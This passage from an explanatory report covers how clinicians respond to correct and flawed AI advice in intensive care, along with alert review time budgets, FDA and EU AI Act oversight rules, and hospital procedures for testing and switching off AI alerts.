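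Participants were right 73.0% of the time without help. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps, but that difference between having heatmaps and not having them could be due to chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better). Some heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates age, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

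The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the accurate one. If these effects carried over to practice, clinicians who get AI advice without heatmaps would therefore do better with no AI once more than about one case in five came with biased advice.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust. Inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was right and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

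### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

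Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the unchanged advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors fell by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the doctors who were offered flawed advice may have scored lower partly because they lacked good advice in three cases. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm, only that trained doctors did considerably worse when the advice was wrong.

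Warnings about individual answers may help more than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which averaged assessments by three LLMs from different model families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

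Other LLMs may detect errors that researchers insert more easily than mistakes that several LLMs tend to make. In an ICU, a traffic light would also add another signal to every alert, and staff might learn to ignore it.

Counting every match with a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias can overstate the bias, because doctors sometimes make the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An LLM-based assistant randomly showed or hid its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, while those who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, presumably because the cases were hard.

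The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%). At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Intensive care doctors in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 ICU doctors in London. The simulated unit had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the recommendations, and each doctor saw four that were safe and two that were extreme overdoses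 or underdoses.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% counting those who asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

Refusing 29% of safe recommendations would matter a lot in a system that was usually right. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who refused at the same rates would stop about 42 of them, along with about 276 safe ones. Only 13% of their refusals would involve an unsafe dose, so managers might come to see most refusals as mistakes. But some refusals of safe recommendations may have been reasonable, because the doctors' own doses varied widely and sepsis treatment has no single correct dose.

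In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse also tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation. A charge nurse has more authority over a colleague than this nurse had over a doctor, so the result doesn't show how many nurses would have resisted as Hart did.

The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on its explanations or look back at the chart and monitor more often. Errors were easier to detect than they would be in a real unit, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure.

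In a larger experiment with harder cases, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six treatment decisions. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

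### When staff dismiss correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting an LLM too little. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors benefited from AI in a 2026 trial by Everett and others, but again didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

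*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors failed to take correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with an LLM's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions, the doctor was initially wrong and the LLM was right, and doctors failed to correct their mistake in 61 of these. In another 48, the doctor was initially right and the LLM was wrong, and doctors gave up the correct answer in 17. Doctors therefore missed more correct answers by resisting good advice than by accepting bad advice, mainly because the LLM was right more often.

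Doctors were more likely to follow the LLM when they thought a source supported its answer, whether or not the answer was right. They adopted its correct answers 76.9% of the time when they saw support and 34.0% when they didn't. When the LLM was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and 2 of 25 without it. The researchers didn't assign sources at random, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

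The format of an explanation can also change which mistakes doctors make. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 answer. The table gives ranges because the results varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

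| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave its diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave its diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked without GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists detect errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong answers less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. More of the benefit came from radiologists accepting correct answers and from GPT-4 being right slightly more often. The reasoning had no significant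 effect when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

None of these LLM experiments tested repeated alerts. Staff have more reason to dismiss an alert when most earlier ones were false, which may be why nurses in the Philadelphia video study responded more slowly.

### What a reviewer can add

Reviewing alerts is worthwhile only if the reviewer can tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose a system sends 100 alerts, of which 12 are true, as with the first version of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. A reviewer who accepted half at random would keep 6 true alerts and 44 false ones. The PPV would still be 12%, and 6 patients would lose their warning. A reviewer who kept 11 true alerts and only 22 false ones would raise the PPV to 33%.

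To do that, the reviewer needs information that the software didn't use. Hart could see the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models also miss how patients walk and how they answer questions. A nurse at the bedside can notice these things, but a doctor in another room who sees only the measurements the software used has less to add. LLMs that read notes can use more of what staff know, but only if someone has written it down.

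Staff also need to know roughly what an alert is based on. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a hospital sepsis system that gave no reasons for its alerts. One nurse wrongly believed it searched the record for keywords, and a doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. A nurse who believes an alert came from a colleague's notes may treat it as a second opinion, even if it is based only on measurements she has already seen.

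### A time budget for alerts

Checking a patient takes time, and a unit can estimate how much:

review time per nurse = alerts per bed per day × beds per nurse × share of the day worked × minutes per review

ICUGuardian, the hourly LLM agent, would produce roughly 63 alerts a day in a 20-bed unit, or 3.15 per bed. A nurse with two patients on a 12-hour shift would therefore receive about three alerts. Festor and colleagues planned about seven minutes per patient for an assessment and a prescription. If each alert took that long to review, the nurse would spend about 22 minutes per shift on alerts.

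The table compares four systems at seven minutes per alert. The figures for the two sepsis models come from San Diego's ICUs and include only false alerts. The figures for the two LLM systems are rough estimates from replayed records.

| System | Alerts per nurse per shift | Nurse's review time | Alerts for one doctor covering 20 beds | Doctor's review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | 0.7 | 5 min | 7 | 0.8 hours |
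| Epic's sepsis model | 3.2 | 22 min | 32 | 3.7 hours |
| ICUGuardian | 3.2 | 22 min | 32 | 3.7 hours |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 7.7 | 54 min | 77 | 8.9 hours |

A nurse could probably manage three reviews a shift, but a doctor covering the whole unit could not spend almost four hours on reviews. Limiting each review to two minutes would cut the total time by about 70%, but might not be long enough to find out why an alert is wrong. These reviews would come on top of the bedside alarms. At the San Francisco rate, spending one minute on each audible alarm would take about three hours of a nurse's shift.

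An average also doesn't show when several alerts arrive close together. If a doctor's 32 alerts came at random, about one in four would arrive within seven minutes of the previous alert, while the doctor was still reviewing that earlier one. Real alerts would probably cluster more, because one deteriorating patient can set off several.

Time pressure may make automation bias more severe without making it more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, participants didn't show automation bias more often when they were short of time, but their answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones.

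A hospital can also base its alert threshold on how much time nurses have to review alerts. If each nurse can spare 20 minutes a shift and a review takes seven minutes, each can do just under three reviews per shift. A 20-bed unit with ten nurses on each of two daily shifts could therefore review about 57 alerts a day. The hospital could set the threshold to keep alerts below that number, then check in silent mode how many patients the system would miss.

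The amount of work needed to find each case matters too. With the second version of Epic's sepsis model, staff in four health systems would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours. At seven minutes each, that is about three to eight hours of work. That might be worthwhile for a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, but not for one who was already on antibiotics.

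### Authority and feedback

Recognising a wrong alert doesn't help the patient if staff have to follow the protocol anyway. Suppose nurses recognise 80% of dangerous orders, object to three-quarters of those, and get the order changed half the time when they object. They would stop 30% of dangerous orders. Training them to recognise every dangerous order would raise this to 38%. If an objection instead paused the order until a doctor had examined the patient, and doctors changed the order in 95% of those cases, nurses would stop 57%.

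In Hart's account, the patient was protected because a doctor happened to overhear the argument. Euronews reports that National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. But nurses can be wrong too, and a mistaken refusal could delay urgent treatment for sepsis. When a nurse objects, a doctor should therefore come to the bedside within minutes, whatever the hospital's legal duties of oversight.

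Nurses also need authority to act when no alert appears. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, several experienced nurses said their staff had suspected that a patient was deteriorating but hadn't acted because the risk score was still below the threshold. One had to remind staff that they could call the emergency team anyway. Holding back because of a low score is also automation bias, even though the software hasn't recommended anything.

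Staff can learn when to trust a system only if they find out whether its alerts were correct. With three alerts a shift and a PPV of 12%, a nurse would see a correct alert about every third shift, and the diagnosis might not be clear until after she had gone home. Hospitals could tell staff whether the alerts they handled were correct, including the ones they dismissed. In San Diego, quick feedback improved how well emergency doctors met or documented a sepsis measure, so it might also improve how staff respond to alerts.

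Developers also need feedback from staff. The team behind the sepsis system that gave no reasons changed its training and documentation after hearing from nurses. A unit could also ask staff to record, with one tap, whether each alert was new information, already known or wrong. After a few weeks, the hospital would know whether its alerts were flagging patients the nurses had missed, which was the question at UC Davis.

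## Rules and hospital procedures for overseeing AI alerts

Hospitals decide how long nurses have to check an alert and whether they may overrule it, while regulators decide whether a company has to prove anything about the software before selling it. In the United States, the regulators' decision depends largely on whether a clinician could check the reasoning behind an alert before acting on it.

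### The FDA's four criteria

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
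2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion for exemption from medical device regulation because clinicians are unlikely to have time to independently review the basis for its recommendations, however clearly it presents them. The FDA also says that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

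Software can also count as a device when the doctor has time to check its reasoning but can't see it. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram. The doctor knows that the developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but not which items it took from the patient's record, how independent the test data were or which variables influenced the suggestion.

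The first criterion also excludes many intensive care tools because they analyze patterns. A single blood pressure reading is medical information and a heart tracing is a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Vital signs taken at separate appointments generally don't form a pattern, but the FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as one.

### What changed in January 2026

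The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, according to the National Law Review. The current version, dated 29 January, made only a minor correction, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions.

The main change in the FDA's 2026 guidance concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score or the probability of a condition counted as a device, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or instruction to fail the third criterion, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* also lists new examples, some relevant to LLM summaries, and subtle changes on time-critical software.

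Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's update incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach. For intensive care, "incremental" is more accurate. The FDA won't enforce the rules for a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The relaxation also covers estimates of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but not predictions of death in hospital that use near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

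### A sepsis score, a summary and an hourly agent

The table matches three designs from earlier sections with the closest examples in the guidance. The FDA hasn't necessarily reached the same conclusion about any particular product.

| Design | Closest FDA example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score that alerts staff | Software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alert | Device (fails criterion 3 or 4) |
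| LLM summary of a patient's record | Patient data reports and summaries | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
| Agent that reviews patients every hour | Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Device (fails criteria 1 and 2, and 3 or 4) |

Adding an LLM as a second check, as in San Diego, probably wouldn't make a sepsis alert exempt. The combined system still warns of a life-threatening condition, and the LLM also blocks some warnings from reaching staff.

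ICUGuardian, the hourly agent, gives a reason for each alert. This helps the doctor, but urgent alerts still leave little time to check the reason. The agent also analyses repeated measurements, so it would probably count as a medical device even if its alerts were less urgent.

The LLM summary is the hardest to classify. A summary that lists a patient's history and latest results resembles the exempt examples, but if the LLM adds "probable sepsis, start antibiotics", it supports an urgent decision. Even describing how the patient's hourly readings have changed might count as analysing a pattern.

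Linking each sentence of a summary to the original note would help a doctor check it, but wouldn't reveal what the LLM had left out. The FDA also recommends that developers describe the data a tool is based on, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. A hospital that builds a summary tool on a general-purpose LLM may not be able to get that information from the LLM's supplier.

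The criteria depend on a product's intended use. If a doctor pastes blood results into a general chatbot and asks for the risk of death, the chatbot's maker may never have offered it for that purpose. The hospital therefore needs its own rules for this kind of use.

### What the FDA required of the Sepsis ImmunoScore

On 2 April 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests, in a model with 1,000 decision trees trained on patient outcomes. Twelve measurements are compulsory, and if any of them is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result".

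Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The main test used stored data from adults whose doctors had ordered a blood culture in an emergency department or hospital. Three physicians reviewed each record to decide whether the patient had sepsis within 24 hours.

| Risk category | Score | Patients | Had sepsis | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0 |
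| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 3 |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 24 |
| Very high | 87.2 or above | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 6 |

If staff treated the top two categories as an alert, sensitivity in these patients would be 82%, specificity 66% and PPV 40%. More than one in five of these patients had sepsis. If only 5% had it, the PPV would fall to about 11%.

The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low-risk category, because a falsely reassuring score could delay treatment. None of them died or needed a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure within 24 hours, but one moved to an ICU. That is somewhat reassuring, but seven patients are too few to show that the cases the software misses are usually mild.

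Two other details make the results less certain. The table includes 151 patients with sepsis, but the summary elsewhere gives 164. The other 13 may have received no score because they lacked a required measurement. The summary also describes the three test hospitals as independent of those used to develop the software, but two of them had supplied 180 patients for tuning it. About half of the test patients came from those two hospitals, so the software might do worse at a new hospital.

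The authorisation doesn't support using the score as an ICU alarm. Prenosis hasn't validated it in ICUs, and the FDA describes it as a one-time test, not a continuous monitor. A score of 20 also doesn't mean a 20% risk. But the new device category allows alarms, which helps explain how the FDA could later clear Bayesian Health's continuous monitor as the same type of device.

In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2024) set conditions for the whole category. Developers must test the software on representative patients, report results for subgroups and show that the intended users can interpret the output correctly where they will use it. They must also show how the output responds to small changes in the inputs, and that risk scores move consistently in one direction as risk rises. An LLM whose estimate changed between identical runs might not meet these requirements.

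The FDA requires the manufacturer of a sepsis tool to monitor the software's performance after launch, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well it is working. It doesn't set a maximum number of alerts or require a trial showing that patients do better. FDA authorisation is therefore evidence that the tool can identify patients at risk, but the hospital still has to find out whether its staff can use the warnings.

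### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The FDA considers whether human review is possible when deciding which software is exempt. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which generally include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

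The Nevada nurse who objected to fluids for a dialysis patient lacked that authority. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing an alert.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply to AI covered by EU medical device law from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Existing medical device law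 continues to apply in the meantime.

The amendments also weakened a duty that already applies to hospitals. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, so a hospital could comply without checking whether its nurses know what an alert is based on.

The rules may change again before 2028. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into medical device law, but the Council of the EU wanted parallel requirements and prevailed. As a compromise, the European Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed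 as high risk*. The Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on that proposal, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The Council expects the full Parliament to vote in early 2027.

### An Australian framework for intensive care

Device law classifies products, but a doctor can use the same LLM to draft a letter and to ask about a drug dose. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies tasks by how much harm an error could cause, whether staff could reverse the resulting decision, and how much clinical judgement they need to act safely on the answer.

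| Tier | Example | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low risk | Drafting a discharge summary | The clinician reviews and edits the draft |
| 2: moderate risk | Summarising a complex case for the ward round | Staff check it against the record, and a senior clinician reviews anything that informs treatment |
| 3: high risk | Estimating a patient's chance of survival | Only in formally governed research or a controlled pilot |

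Tier 3 also includes triage, drug doses, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions. Asking ChatGPT for a patient's risk of death, as the Taiwanese researchers did, would clearly fall in this tier. An agent that runs every hour to warn of deterioration probably would too, because its alerts are urgent and affect which patients staff see first.

The boundaries between tiers are less clear in practice. The framework puts a task in tier 3 if acting on the output requires "autonomous clinical judgement". Almost every decision in an ICU requires judgement, so a strict reader could put most ward-round summaries there as well. The low-risk tier also depends on staff easily noticing errors. But a discharge summary that omits a blood thinner may still read well, and the patient's next doctor may not know that anything is missing.

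Devanand and colleagues also warn of "tier creep". A doctor might ask for a summary of the night's events, then ask why the blood pressure fell, and finally ask what to do about the noradrenaline. By the third question, the doctor is using the LLM for a task the framework prohibits in routine care. Devanand and colleagues recommend that staff reassess the task as they go and, if an answer is implausible or potentially harmful, stop and report the problem.

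The six researchers agreed on the tiers through discussion and describe the framework as a starting point for research. They haven't tested whether it makes care safer. It is still useful for an ICU whose staff already use chatbots informally, because it gives them a rule to follow before the hospital adopts a formal product.

The AI Clinical Use Guide from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care holds clinicians accountable for AI output that informs their decisions. It also calls for openness with patients and oversight in proportion to risk. In the United States, the Joint Commission's alarm goal already requires written rules on who may change or switch off an alarm. A hospital could extend those rules to software alerts.

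### Testing an alert before staff see it

Before testing an alert in silent mode, a hospital should decide which event to predict, how early a warning must come and what result would justify going live. Otherwise, it could easily choose whichever definition makes the system look best. The hospital should also report ICU results separately and review a sample of patients who didn't trigger an alert.

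Such a test can take a long time. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 60 patients with the event. If 5% of patients have the event, the test needs about 1,200 patients, which would take a unit that treats 1,000 a year more than a year. A shorter test can still reveal problems with the data or the number of alerts.

The hospital can use the same data to recalibrate the risks, then check the correction on later patients. It has to reset the alert threshold at the same time. Suppose the original model raises an alert at 50%, and recalibration lowers every estimate so that 50% becomes 12%. If the threshold stays at 50%, the system will alert staff only about patients whose original estimate was at least 88%, so staff will no longer be warned about many patients.

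Some products, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, have a locked model, so a hospital can check the results locally but can't refit the model. With an LLM, the hospital has to repeat the silent test after any change to the model or prompt.

Silent mode can't show how staff will respond to an alert. A hospital that plans to introduce an alert in several units could switch it on unit by unit in a random order, as the Saudi SCREEN trial did, and compare patient outcomes. This takes little more work than an ordinary rollout and gives much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

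### Alert limits, monitoring and the off switch

A unit can limit its alerts to the number its staff have time for, such as the 57 a day estimated earlier for 20 beds. The limit has to cover every alert system in the unit, so a new system may have to replace an old one.

When alerts repeatedly exceed the limit, it is safer to change the threshold, merge duplicate alerts or find more staff than to enforce the limit as a daily quota. Software that stopped after 57 alerts would block the 58th even if that patient was the sickest in the unit.

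After launch, the hospital should count alerts every day and regularly check sensitivity, PPV and calibration. A control chart of the daily counts can show when something has changed. If a unit averages 30 alerts a day and they occur independently, the standard deviation is about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so a day with more than about 46 alerts, three standard deviations above average, is rare enough to investigate. Real alerts tend to cluster, so the unit should use its silent-mode data to set the exact limit. A sudden drop also needs investigation, because a broken data connection can reduce the number of alerts.

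A useful alert can look false if staff act on it and the patient doesn't deteriorate, so the hospital should also review a sample of charts, including those of patients who deteriorated without an alert.

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020, and every hospital needs someone who can do so at any hour. Hospitals could divide that authority by the size of the decision:

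- The bedside nurse or doctor can dismiss an alert and record why.
- The senior doctor on duty can pause alerts for one patient or the whole unit.
- A named clinical lead, with the technical team, decides whether to restart, change or withdraw the system.

Switching off AI alerts also has risks, because staff may have come to expect them. The unit should tell everyone on shift that the alerts have stopped and return to a method staff have practised, such as scheduled checks of the patients most at risk.

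### Who is responsible when nobody has time

Critics argue that keeping a "human in the loop" protects the hospital and the manufacturer more than the patient. For example, a doctor covering a whole unit at night might receive more alerts than she has time to review. She would be responsible for the decision if she followed a wrong alert, and the software would have recorded when she dismissed a correct one. The Australian framework leaves clinical responsibility with the treating clinician in every tier, and Devanand and colleagues acknowledge that the law on LLM-informed decisions remains unclear.

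A clinician can be responsible for her own decision without being responsible for the whole system. Devanand and colleagues expect health services to take on more responsibility for validation, training and oversight once they build an LLM into routine work. Bedside staff may also have information that the software lacks, as a nurse in Nevada did.

That reply is convincing only if the hospital gives clinicians time to review the alerts. The FDA regulates urgent alerts as devices partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review them properly, so a hospital can hardly treat their review as its main safeguard. The hospital should record its estimate of the review time, the staffing it assumed and how often the number of alerts exceeded the limit. If a doctor misses an alert on a night with twice the planned number of alerts, the investigation should begin with the staffing and the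 threshold.

### Whether strict rules delay useful tools

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions the law didn't require and held back new software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Reviews can be slow. The law gives the FDA 120 days to classify a new type of device, but the Sepsis ImmunoScore took 333 days from application to authorisation, though the FDA may have spent some of that time waiting for information from the company.

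Delaying a system that works can lead to avoidable deaths. In a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year and a mortality of 10%, a 333-day delay to a system that prevented one in ten of those deaths would result in about nine more deaths. If the system had no effect, the delay would cause no deaths and would spare patients some unnecessary treatment. Nobody can know whether the system works before testing it.

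The history of sepsis software suggests that insufficient testing has been at least as serious a problem as delay. MedTech Dive notes that hospitals were using sepsis tools without FDA review before 2024. Epic's first model was in wide use before outside researchers tested it properly. Later products can also take the FDA's quicker equivalence route, as Bayesian Health's did.

The case for lighter rules is stronger for summaries and other tools that staff have time to check, and the FDA already exempts many of these. A hospital waiting for an urgent alert system to be authorised can use some of that time to prepare its data connections, agree on a threshold and, where the rules and the manufacturer allow it, run the software in silent mode. It would need to do most of this work even if authorisation were immediate.
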